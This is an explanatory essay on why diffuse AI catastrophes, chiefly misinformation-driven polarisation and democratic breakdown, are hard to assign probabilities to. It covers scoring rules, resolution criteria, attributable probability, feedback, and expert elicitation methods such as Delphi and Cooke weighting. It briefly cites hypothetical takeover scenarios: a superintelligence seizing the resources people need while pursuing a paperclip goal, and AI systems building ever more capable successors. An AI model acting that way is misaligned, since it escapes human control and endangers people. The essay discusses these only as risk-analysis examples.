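# Estimating how likely diffuse AI catastrophes are, with misinformation-driven polarisation as the main case

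## What a diffuse AI catastrophe is

A diffuse AI catastrophe is a very large harm that artificial intelligence contributes to and that builds up through many small events, with no single triggering moment. In one much-discussed example, convincing falsehoods become easy to make, people trust each other and their institutions less, and a democracy gradually loses the ability to settle disputes or govern itself. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can attach a useful probability to such an outcome, partly because of the kind of outcome it is.

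### Sudden and accumulating harm

By contrast, if someone used AI to help design a pathogen and then released it, the resulting pandemic would have a place of origin, a rough start date and a rising death count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI dangers, illustrates the possible scale with the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Such an event might be hard to predict, but observers would know it had happened, and investigators would have a specific cause to look for.

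In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) named the two patterns, and later writers have adopted her terms. She writes about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. Her example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that seizes the resources people need to live while pursuing a harmless-looking goal such as making paperclips. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

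A decisive catastrophe begins with one AI system that reaches almost every part of the economy and infrastructure, and nothing is strong enough to check it. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many ordinary AI systems, each of which harms a limited area, such as a labour market or an election. These harms then worsen each other, and society becomes less able to correct itself. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which emissions that each look trivial add up to a significant total.

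She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040. Years of deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or audio), mass surveillance, job losses and insecure household devices have left societies fragile. A cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and distrust created by years of manipulation makes it harder to restore order. The attack matters in this story mainly because societies were already fragile.

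Kasirzadeh's accumulative path therefore ends in a moment that people could date, but a diffuse catastrophe need not. What Grey and Segerie call "epistemic erosion" is closer to a diffuse catastrophe. A society gradually loses its ability to tell fact from fiction, and its collective decisions get steadily worse "without any single decisive failure". Researchers may still assign a date afterwards, such as when a project first lists a country as an autocracy, but that date shows when the harm crossed a threshold on their scale, not what caused it.

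The stakes also differ. Grey and Segerie class the failure of democratic institutions under disinformation as a catastrophic risk, meaning one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but usually leaves room for recovery. They reserve "existential" for permanent harm. Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse would spread but a much weaker reason to think it would be permanent, and countries have returned from autocracy to democracy before. The misinformation scenario therefore seems to belong in the catastrophic category, at least as long as it concerns only some countries.

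### The misinformation scenario, link by link

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, set out most of the scenario a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It can be written as a chain of four links:

1. AI makes persuasive or false content cheap.
2. Exposure to this content changes what people believe and whom they trust.
3. Affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust between political camps, rises.
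4. Institutions stop working, or democracy breaks down.

Content has already become cheaper to produce. Some of it is misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whatever the intent. Disinformation is misinformation meant to deceive. A story someone invents about rigged voting machines is disinformation, but an uncle who believes the story and forwards it is spreading misinformation. The first link covers more than either term because persuasive content can also be accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence that AI systems can produce manipulative content has grown since January 2025, and hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day, much of it harmless or useful.

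There is less evidence that exposure changes people's minds. The same report describes evidence of real-world manipulation as limited, and notes theoretical work and simulations in which distribution costs and the difficulty of persuading people constrain the effects. Fabricated articles have no effect if nobody reads them, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation might fail, recommends judging information disorder by its effect on people's ability to coordinate. It warns that the quantity of synthetic content is not a sufficient measure.

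Trust could fall even if few people believe the fakes. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that once people know how easily others can fabricate and target content, they may find it harder to judge any source, even reliable ones. Grey and Segerie describe a possible end state in which people give up trying to find out what is true because checking seems futile. A study that finds few people deceived by a fake video would therefore test only half of the second link.

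Polarisation can be ideological, meaning that political camps disagree over policy, or affective, meaning that they dislike and distrust each other. The scenario depends mostly on the affective kind. Two voters may want nearly the same tax rate and still regard each other's parties as dangerous and dishonest. A false story that the other side steals elections could deepen this hostility without changing anybody's opinion on tax. Clarke and Whittlestone imagine many groups using AI persuasion tools at once, until the public splits into isolated communities with little dialogue between them.

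Researchers disagree about whether even older AI technology has this effect. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) report a suggestion that social media recommendation algorithms have worsened online polarisation, which other researchers dispute. Whittlestone and Clarke say the question is hard to settle because only the social media companies hold the data needed for a thorough analysis, and they have little incentive to publish it.

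The last link includes two outcomes, one much more clearly defined than the other. Democratic breakdown means a country's change from democracy to autocracy, as coded by a named dataset. The Varieties of Democracy project, for example, sorts countries each year into two democratic and two autocratic types, so a move from either democratic type to either autocratic type counts as a breakdown. "Institutions stop working" has no comparable rule. A partial example is that many people were reluctant to get vaccinated or wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Clarke and Whittlestone think likely came from too little trust in public health advice. Governments kept functioning, but they had more trouble getting people to act together.

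Democracies have broken down many times, but it is still a conjecture that AI-made misinformation could cause a breakdown or make one noticeably more likely. The chain is also a simplification, because it runs in only one direction. Fact-checking does little to protect people who distrust fact-checkers, as Grey and Segerie observe, so a loss of trust may make the next falsehood more effective. Such feedback loops are the main reason to fear that small effects could add up, but nobody has yet shown how strong the loops are.

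### Probabilities, calibration and scores

A subjective probability measures how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Someone who puts a 10% probability on a democratic breakdown should consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. An insurer's estimate of car accidents is based on thousands of past accidents among similar drivers. A subjective probability may also draw on such records, but it can be based on judgement alone, and readers can't tell which from the number.

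One way to check a forecaster is to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of many events, about one in ten of them will happen. A single event is almost never enough to judge a forecaster, because events correctly given a 10% probability still happen about one time in ten.

Scoring rules turn each forecast into a number once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

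Brier score = (forecast − result)²

A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, and lower is better. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. Written as a penalty, it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so the same 10% forecast scores about 2.30 if the event happens and about 0.11 if it does not.

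Suppose that forecasters consider ten democracies, and that one of the ten breaks down within the period in question. Four forecasters would receive these average scores:

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every country | 0.100 | infinite |
| 10% for every country | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 30% for every country | 0.130 | 0.441 |
| 60% for the country that broke down, 5% for each of the others | 0.018 | 0.097 |

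Of the forecasters who give every country the same probability, the one who says 10% scores best under both rules, because one country in ten did break down. In general, both rules give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The forecaster in the bottom row scores better still by distinguishing between countries. Calibration alone does not require this, because a forecaster who gives the average rate for every country can be perfectly calibrated and still quite uninformative.

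The rules differ in how they penalise the forecaster who said 0%. The Brier penalty is barely larger than that for the best uniform forecast, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so no later success can offset it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention this as a reason the forecasting website Metaculus adopted the logarithmic rule, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Neither rule can be used to score a forecast until the outcome is known, which is a severe restriction for a catastrophe that builds up over decades.

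### Four views on the missing number

Researchers have responded to the difficulty in four ways. Some ask experts anyway. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts judge 24 AI risks, including false information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey question on the chance of top-ten economies sliding into authoritarianism. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep such numbers out of policy, though their argument is about human extinction, which has no past cases to learn from, while democratic breakdown has many. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants experts to state separately how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much remains unknown. The fourth approach is to build the estimate from measured parts, as scientists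 do when they infer the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this method for asteroids but do not think anyone can apply it to AI.

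## Why these scenarios are harder to put a number on

Sudden catastrophes are already hard to forecast, partly because forecasters have usually seen only much smaller ones. The blogger titotal illustrates this with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In a dataset of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, attacks become rarer along a regular curve as the death toll rises. If that curve continued up to the whole human population, the chance of an attack causing extinction in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. But the recorded death tolls span only three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the extrapolation adds seven more. If the true curve bent slightly downwards, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

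The wording of a question can matter even more. In a 2023 survey that titotal discusses, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. The institute later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

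Estimates of democratic breakdown should be less vulnerable to both problems. Democracies have broken down completely many times, and a forecaster who knows this is unlikely to treat breakdown as a one-in-a-million event. But the misinformation scenario is hard to estimate for other reasons, first because it is unclear what would count as the scenario happening.

### No agreed threshold or date

Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, use a clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear enough to be given a probability. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every event and measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgement. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what any of it means. Ronald Howard, who set out the test in *Decision Analysis* (1988), wanted people to understand a question before they argued about the answer.

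Even a clairvoyant couldn't answer "Will there be a terrible pandemic?" without asking how terrible. An easy fix is to ask whether a new disease will kill at least 10% of the world's population before 2050. The exact percentage makes little difference to when the threshold is crossed, because a fast-moving disease that kills 10% of people probably passed 5% only months earlier.

In a gradual decline, the threshold for calling it a catastrophe can matter a great deal. Suppose 60% of a country's people trust its courts, and the figure drops by one point a year. A forecaster who thinks the catastrophe begins at 50% will date it 20 years earlier than one who thinks it begins at 30%, although both expect the same decline.

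Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, ran into this problem with one of the scenarios in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). About 500 people, including government staff and foresight experts, rated the likelihood and impact of 35 possible disruptions, from ecosystem collapse to world war, on a scale of 1 to 5. They also said how many years away each disruption could be, from one to ten or more. Each came with a short description in the present tense, as if it had already happened.

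"People cannot tell what is true and what is not" ranked first for likelihood and impact combined, with the highest average rating for likelihood and the eighth highest for impact. Respondents thought on average that it could happen in about three years, or around 2027. In the scenario, content made by people and by AI floods the information ecosystem, misinformation makes it "almost impossible to know what is fake or real", and people find it much harder to know whom to trust.

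A committee meeting in late 2027 to decide whether this has happened could face conflicting evidence. Most Canadians might say in a poll that they can no longer tell real news from fake, while most volunteers in an experiment could. Even the clairvoyant, who knows the result of every poll and experiment and what every Canadian believes, would have to ask how many people have to be confused, about which subjects, and how close to impossible "almost impossible" is.

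Because the description was vague, two respondents who expected the same future could have rated its likelihood 2 and 5. The average therefore mixes differences in what respondents expected with differences in how they read the description. The timeline started at one year, which left no suitable answer for anyone who thought the scenario had already come true. A rating of 4 out of 5 is also not a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

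Policy Horizons Canada says that its scenarios are not forecasts. It wants officials to think about what they would do, and a vivid description may be better for that than a precise one. But readers can't use the ranking to estimate how likely the scenario is.

### A question that passes

The survey's tenth-ranked disruption, "Democratic systems break down", which respondents thought could happen in about six years, is easier to make precise. In its description, authoritarian regimes "vastly outnumber democracies". *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, a small difference. However, it also found that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, so a reader who counts people instead of countries might say that this part of the description has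 already come true.

Forecasters try to prevent such disputes with resolution criteria, the written rule by which anyone could later tell whether a forecast event happened. With a named dataset, named countries and a ten-year limit, the last link of the misinformation scenario could become this question:

> Will the Regimes of the World classification in V-Dem's 2037 data release list at least one of Canada, Denmark, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States as an electoral or closed autocracy for any year from 2027 to 2036?

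All five countries are currently democracies under this classification, but they differ in how secure they look. Denmark has one of the highest scores in the world, while Nord and colleagues list Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that are becoming less democratic.

The clairvoyant could answer the question by looking at a spreadsheet, because V-Dem's experts have already made the judgements that she can't. According to Our World in Data's guide to the classification, *The “Regimes of the World” data*, an average of five experts per topic rate specific matters such as election fraud, and a statistical model combines their ratings. A country counts as a democracy if it holds free and fair multi-party elections and scores above 0.5 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1.

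Applying a sharp cutoff to gradual change can produce odd results. At one point V-Dem classified Zambia as an autocracy from 1994 to 2004, when it scored 0.49, and as a democracy from 2005 to 2007, although its score had barely changed.

The question specifies a release because V-Dem recalculates every past year each time it updates the data. One edition may therefore classify a country as an autocracy in a given year, and the next may classify it as a democracy in that same year. The question also specifies V-Dem's own classification because Our World in Data publishes an amended one, with different rules for leaders who seized power after an earlier election.

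This precision leaves out a lot. In 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, and Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints fell by a third that year. According to Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, V-Dem still considers the country an electoral democracy with free and fair elections. The answer to the question would be no even if all five countries were in that condition from 2027 to 2036.

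Truth, trust and AI also don't appear in the question. A military coup would count even if misinformation had nothing to do with it. If a country's citizens gave up on telling fact from fiction but its elections stayed fair, it would not count. A breakdown in 2038 would come too late to count. A government that can't persuade people to take a vaccine in an epidemic may be failing badly, but that failure doesn't make it an autocracy.

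*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. It recommends asking some questions that are easy to settle but loosely connected to the danger, and others that are closely connected but hard to settle. A forecaster could, for example, pair the five-country question with one about how coldly each party's supporters rate the other party in a named national survey.

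Forecasting sudden catastrophes involves the same trade-off, because policymakers can't wait until 2100 to learn which forecasters were right. But the precise question about a pandemic's death toll is also the one people care about, whereas the five-country question is a proxy for something broader.

### No close reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and the base rate is how often the event occurred among them. For the five-country question, a forecaster could start with every democracy since 1900. That class contains many breakdowns, but a lot of them were in countries far poorer than Denmark that had been democracies for far less time. If the forecaster keeps only rich, long-established democracies, the cases are more comparable but include very few breakdowns. If she also keeps only cases where anyone in the country could produce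 convincing falsehoods in seconds, she has only a few years of data.

A forecaster also has to decide how far back to look. Nord and colleagues identify 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Many of these declines are not democratic breakdowns, since some of the countries are still democracies and others were already autocracies. But the increase suggests that the average over the past century may be a poor guide to the next ten years.

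Sudden AI catastrophes are even harder to estimate from past events. Narayanan and Kapoor object to extinction forecasts largely because there is no reference class, or set of similar past events, to base them on. The record of democratic breakdowns is long enough to estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a breakdown happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. But that rate covers breakdowns from every cause, while this scenario concerns only those caused by misinformation-driven polarisation.

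### AI's share of the probability

Suppose one of the five countries does become an autocracy by 2036. That alone would not show that AI had anything to do with it. To estimate AI's contribution, a forecaster needs the attributable probability, which is the difference between two probabilities:

Attributable probability = P(breakdown with AI) − P(breakdown in the same world without AI)

If a forecaster puts the probability of a breakdown at 12% with AI and 9% without it, the probability attributable to AI is 3 percentage points. This difference can also be negative, because AI might prevent some breakdowns, for instance by helping journalists expose corruption. A small difference between two uncertain numbers is especially hard to estimate. If the probability with AI could be from 8% to 16%, and the probability without it from 5% to 13%, the difference could be from −5 to +11 points. The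 range would be narrower if the forecaster's errors affected both estimates in the same way, for example if she overestimated the risk of military coups in both cases.

The second probability concerns a world without AI, which nobody can observe because history happens only once and AI is part of it. Even the clairvoyant could not settle the question, because she knows everything that will happen but not what would have happened otherwise. The question is also ambiguous, because "without AI" could mean a world without chatbots and image generators, or one that also lacks the recommendation algorithms that social media companies used long before. Removing either would change the economy and perhaps who won past elections, so it is unclear what "the same world" would still have in common with this one.

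Scientists often use a comparison group to estimate an effect. They can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it, but they can compare many patients who took it with similar patients who did not. A good comparison group is hard to find for AI's effect on democracy. AI tools spread to most countries within a few years, false stories cross borders, and the countries that restrict AI most heavily may differ politically in other ways. Researchers can run experiments on smaller steps, such as whether a fabricated article changes readers' opinions, but they can't randomly assign some countries to go without AI for a decade.

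AI's contribution to democratic decline is even harder to isolate because the decline has more direct causes. Nord and colleagues find that 32 of the 44 governments that were becoming more autocratic in 2025 censored the media, and 30 repressed civil society. They could have decided to do so without any influence from AI. AI might have helped these governments win office, but a count of censorship measures can't show how people would have voted if they had read fewer false stories.

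Karger and colleagues face a similar problem in judging policies, because they measure a policy's benefit as the probability of a disaster without it minus the probability with it. They acknowledge that nobody can ever check such claims objectively. Their partial solution is to have two teams of skilled forecasters each predict the other's median answer, which gives the teams quick feedback and a reason to think carefully. If the teams agree, their estimate is probably less arbitrary than one person's guess, but the researchers concede that both teams could share the same misconception.

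Sudden catastrophes share this obstacle to varying degrees. If a superintelligence seizes the resources people need to live, the no-AI probability is zero by definition, and the whole risk is attributable to AI. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, someone has to judge whether the terrorist would have succeeded without it. Investigators might find a record of the conversations and see which steps the terrorist could not have managed alone, but nobody could use such records to reconstruct why millions of people stopped trusting their election officials.

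### Feedback between the links

The misinformation scenario has four links, so a forecaster might estimate a probability for each and multiply them. titotal recounts that the forecaster Nate Silver did this in 2015 for Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, or about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as more independent than they were, since a candidate who survives one stage has probably become stronger for the next.

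A forecaster can correct for dependence between the links in a chain of events by estimating the probability of each link on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. Feedback adds a further problem because later links also affect earlier ones, as when distrust makes the next false story more effective. The forecaster then has to model the process over time, and small differences in the strength of the feedback greatly affect the estimate.

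A simple model shows how. Suppose misinformation directly lowers trust in a country by one point a year, on a 100-point scale, and each point already lost adds a fraction *b* of a point to the next year's loss:

Total loss next year = total loss this year + 1 + *b* × total loss this year

If people adapt instead, perhaps by checking stories more carefully, *b* is negative. With invented values, the total losses are:

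| Feedback (*b*) | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1.95 points | 13 points |
| 0 | 2.00 points | 20 points |
| 0.05 | 2.05 points | 33 points |
| 0.10 | 2.10 points | 57 points |

After two years, the four countries are too similar for an ordinary opinion poll to distinguish. After 20 years, one has adapted reasonably well and another has fallen by more than half the scale. Real societies won't follow such a simple equation, but the same problem applies to them. A short study can measure the direct effect accurately and still provide very little information about the eventual harm.

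Policy Horizons Canada also asked respondents which disruptions would make others more likely. It identified six that seemed closely linked, including the loss of truth, AI running wild and democratic breakdown, and concluded that the links make each one even more probable. That would follow only if the respondents had ignored the links in their original ratings. A forecaster might give democratic breakdown a 20% chance if people can't tell what is true and a 5% chance if they can. If she considers the two situations equally likely, her overall probability is 12.5%, which already includes the link. Links do make it more likely that several disruptions happen together, which is a good reason to prepare for combinations.

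Sudden catastrophes can involve feedback too. In an epidemic, each patient may infect several others, but this happens within days or weeks, so epidemiologists can soon estimate how fast the disease is spreading. The feedback is harder to estimate in a scenario where AI systems build ever more capable successors, since its strength might become clear only when it was too late to act. Karger and colleagues suggest letting forecasters practise on simulated worlds, where they can learn to distinguish systems that settle down from systems that run out of control. This may improve their judgement, but they can't learn the value of *b* in a real country from a simulation.

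### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose forecasters publish a 20% probability of breakdown for each of ten democracies, and the governments respond by protecting their courts and election authorities, which halves the risk. On average, one country will break down instead of two, and the forecasters will appear to have exaggerated even though their warning helped reduce the risk.

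Forecasters could try to allow for people's reactions before they publish. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody issues a warning, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers it by half a point. A forecast of about 13% would then remain correct after people react to it, because it would lower the risk by about 6.5 points. But nobody knows how strongly people will react, or whether a government will use the warning as an excuse to restrict the press.

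Warnings can change the likelihood of both sudden and diffuse catastrophes. If experts publicise the danger of engineered pathogens, companies that sell synthetic DNA may screen their customers more carefully. But worrying about a pathogen doesn't make it more infectious, whereas a warning about misinformation may do some of the damage it describes, by making people doubt reliable sources too. A losing candidate could cite a forecast of democratic breakdown as evidence that the election was rigged.

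### Measurements that the harm distorts

Researchers usually track trust with surveys, and people who trust nobody may be less willing to answer them. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 600 trust public institutions and 400 do not. If half of each group responds to a survey, researchers get the correct figure of 60%. Ten years later, only 400 people trust institutions. Half of them still respond, but only a fifth of the other 600 do. The researchers receive 200 trusting answers and 120 distrustful ones, and report that trust has risen to 62.5% when it has fallen to 40%.

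Statisticians can correct for some kinds of non-response. If too few young people answer a survey, statisticians can give more weight to those who do, because a census shows how many young people there are. This correction is much harder to make for people who distrust institutions, because no census counts them.

The five-country question avoids opinion polls but depends on V-Dem's experts. According to Our World in Data, they are mainly academics and people who work in the media or civil society, and many live in the country they assess. Governments that are becoming autocratic often target these groups. If experts emigrate or become afraid to answer, V-Dem may have to rely more on observers abroad.

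V-Dem partly protects against this. It has found that experts tend to judge their own country more harshly than outsiders do, and its statistical model adjusts for the difference. It also asks experts to rate imaginary countries, which helps show which experts are unusually strict or lenient. These methods work less well when all of a country's experts make the same mistake, as they might if a government had censored the only good evidence of election fraud.

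People might dispute even accurate measurements. If V-Dem classified a country as an autocracy, the government could dismiss V-Dem's experts as foreign-funded partisans, and many citizens might agree. People in the country could argue indefinitely about the answer to the five-country question, even though the clairvoyant would know it.

A sudden catastrophe can also destroy the means of measuring it, but if enough people survive, historians can estimate the death toll years later from burials and censuses. If people ignore a survey in 2031 about how much they trust each other, researchers can't go back later and collect the answers they would have given then.

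## The case for asking experts for numbers anyway

A government that spends more on preparing for pandemics than on protecting elections has made a judgement about the two dangers, even if nobody wrote down a probability for either. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep forecasts of AI-caused extinction out of policy, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they accept that governments must prioritise, and remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. People who favour asking experts argue that officials will rely on somebody's sense of what is likely anyway, so that person should state it in a form others can check.

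### What numbers add to words

Molly Hickman defended this view in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She worked for Metaculus and had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She argues, among other things, that people make claims about the future all the time, often in words that listeners understand differently. She reproduces a chart by Richards Heuer, a writer on intelligence analysis, who asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases. If two advisers tell a minister that a democratic breakdown is "unlikely", one may mean 2% and the other 30%, and the minister will think they agree. Percentages prevent that misunderstanding, though not the kind that comes from a vaguely worded question.

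Numbers also let people check whether someone's beliefs fit together. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who sees a 1% chance of such an attack, would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The other person sees an 80% chance and has mostly allowed for it already, so he would raise his estimate only to 10.2%.

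The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. She starts with a total risk of one in a million, but a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by the one-in-a-thousand risk that would follow it is one in 100,000, which is ten times higher. Hickman describes the sceptic's change as tenfold, which would have been consistent, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase. The mistake helps Hickman's case for asking for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only gone from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

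Hickman argues that forecasters don't need a clear reference class. She cites James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, who compared forecasting nuclear war to predicting the 2024 US election using only the results from before 1804. Acton still thinks the exercise is worthwhile, partly because it makes forecasters ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. In the misinformation scenario, a forecaster could similarly say how much her estimate for one of the five democracies would rise if a losing candidate used a fabricated video of ballot-stuffing to persuade most of his party that he had won.

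Estimates can also track a changing situation. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. News coverage in those weeks was harder to interpret. On 9 February, for example, Al Jazeera published a piece under a headline saying that Russia would not invade. Hickman chose this single success after she knew the outcome, so it is weak evidence about calibration. It was also a favourable case, because satellites could photograph the troops and the question was settled within eleven weeks. No event comparable to the invasion would show forecasters that a society had lost its ability to agree on facts.

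Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a forecasting tournament on existential risks might produce different numbers if someone repeated it. Hickman considers that a strength, since estimates should change with the evidence. Hickman is right if the same people change their minds for reasons they can explain. But if organisers recruit a new panel and the average rises from 5% to 10%, the evidence may have changed or the new panel may be more worried.

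Disagreement is easier to study when people give numbers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, had experts arrange such questions in branching diagrams, in which each answer leads to the next question. Hickman reports that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview. Short-term questions may therefore show people why they disagree without bringing them much closer together.

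### Delphi and IDEA

Nobody who makes this case has to defend asking a few professors for their first guess. Structured expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure designed to limit bias and record reasons. The best-known procedure is the Delphi study, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

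1. Each expert reads the same briefing material and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing anyone else's.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and of the arguments for higher and lower values.
3. The experts revise their estimates if they wish, and the facilitator may repeat the process.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group. The written reasons help the facilitator see whether two experts disagree about the world or have only read the question differently.

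The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which ecologists and biosecurity researchers often use, adds a discussion. Experts first research the question alone, then privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. After seeing everyone's anonymous answers, they discuss them with a facilitator, who asks them to share evidence and clear up confusion about the wording. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organisers average these estimates.

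For the five-country question, the discussion might reveal that one expert had forgotten that a military coup would count. It might also let a confident speaker persuade the group of something false, a risk a purely written Delphi study reduces.

### Weighting experts by test questions

In both procedures, the organisers usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed an alternative, the classical model, in which an expert's weight depends on her answers to test questions. Analysts choose perhaps ten questions whose answers they know and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a median and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer, with a 5% chance that the answer is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

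Analysts then calculate two scores for each expert. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't earn much weight by saying that almost anything is possible. The basic formula is:

Weight = calibration score × information score

Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who score below it. They then divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 100%.

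Suppose three experts estimate the probability that trust in a country's election officials will fall by at least 20 points in ten years. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about one true answer in ten. With invented estimates and information scores, and misses split evenly between too high and too low, the results are:

| Expert | Misses out of 10 | Calibration score | Information score | Share of weight | Estimate |
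|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% | 4% |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% | 10% |
| C | 6 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.5% | 40% |

The simple average of the three estimates is 18%, but the weighted average is about 5%, because Expert C, who is the most worried, gets almost no weight. C's ranges were narrow, which gave C a high information score, but too many of them were wrong. If A had said 40% and C had said 4%, the simple average would still be 18%, but the weighted average would be about 35%.

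The test questions are useful only if they measure the right skill. Analysts can test an engineer who estimates how often a valve fails by asking about valves with long maintenance records. For the misinformation scenario, they could ask about unpublished experiments on fabricated articles, or next year's V-Dem scores. An expert who answers these well understands how readers react to one article, or how much a country's score usually changes in a year. She may still be wrong about how falling trust and misinformation reinforce each other over 20 years, and nobody has watched that process with today's AI for long enough to write test questions about it. Analysts could draw more questions from older history, but experts on democracy already know many of the answers.

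### What 272 experts said about false information

The largest recent attempt to put numbers on these risks is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, with 214 participants completing all three. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The survey form carried over their previous answers, which saved effort but may have encouraged people to leave them unchanged.

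For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. This is much more informative than a single rating. On a scale of 1 to 5, an expert who is certain of substantial harm, the middle level, and one who splits the points equally between negligible and catastrophic harm would both average 3. But their points show that the first sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees a 50% chance. *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, uses the points to calculate an expected severity for each risk, by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results.

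Participants did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor the answers. They admit that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

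Under business as usual, the experts put the chance that false or misleading information would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 12.8% on average (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). The risk's expected severity was 3.44, the fifth highest of the 24 risks. The average chance fell to 7% with pragmatic mitigations, according to PPC Land's trade press article *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

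The confidence interval, 8.9% to 18.1%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not make the true probability likely to fall in that range, because all the experts could share the same mistake. The interval also doesn't directly show how much they disagreed, but it can be used to make a rough estimate. Participants rated only risks within their own expertise, which for 71 of the 272 included false information. If about that many answered, an interval this wide implies that their estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 12.8%. Since no estimate can be below zero, many experts must have answered well under the average and a few far above it. Saeri and colleagues say that across the study, experts differed most in the probability they gave to catastrophe.

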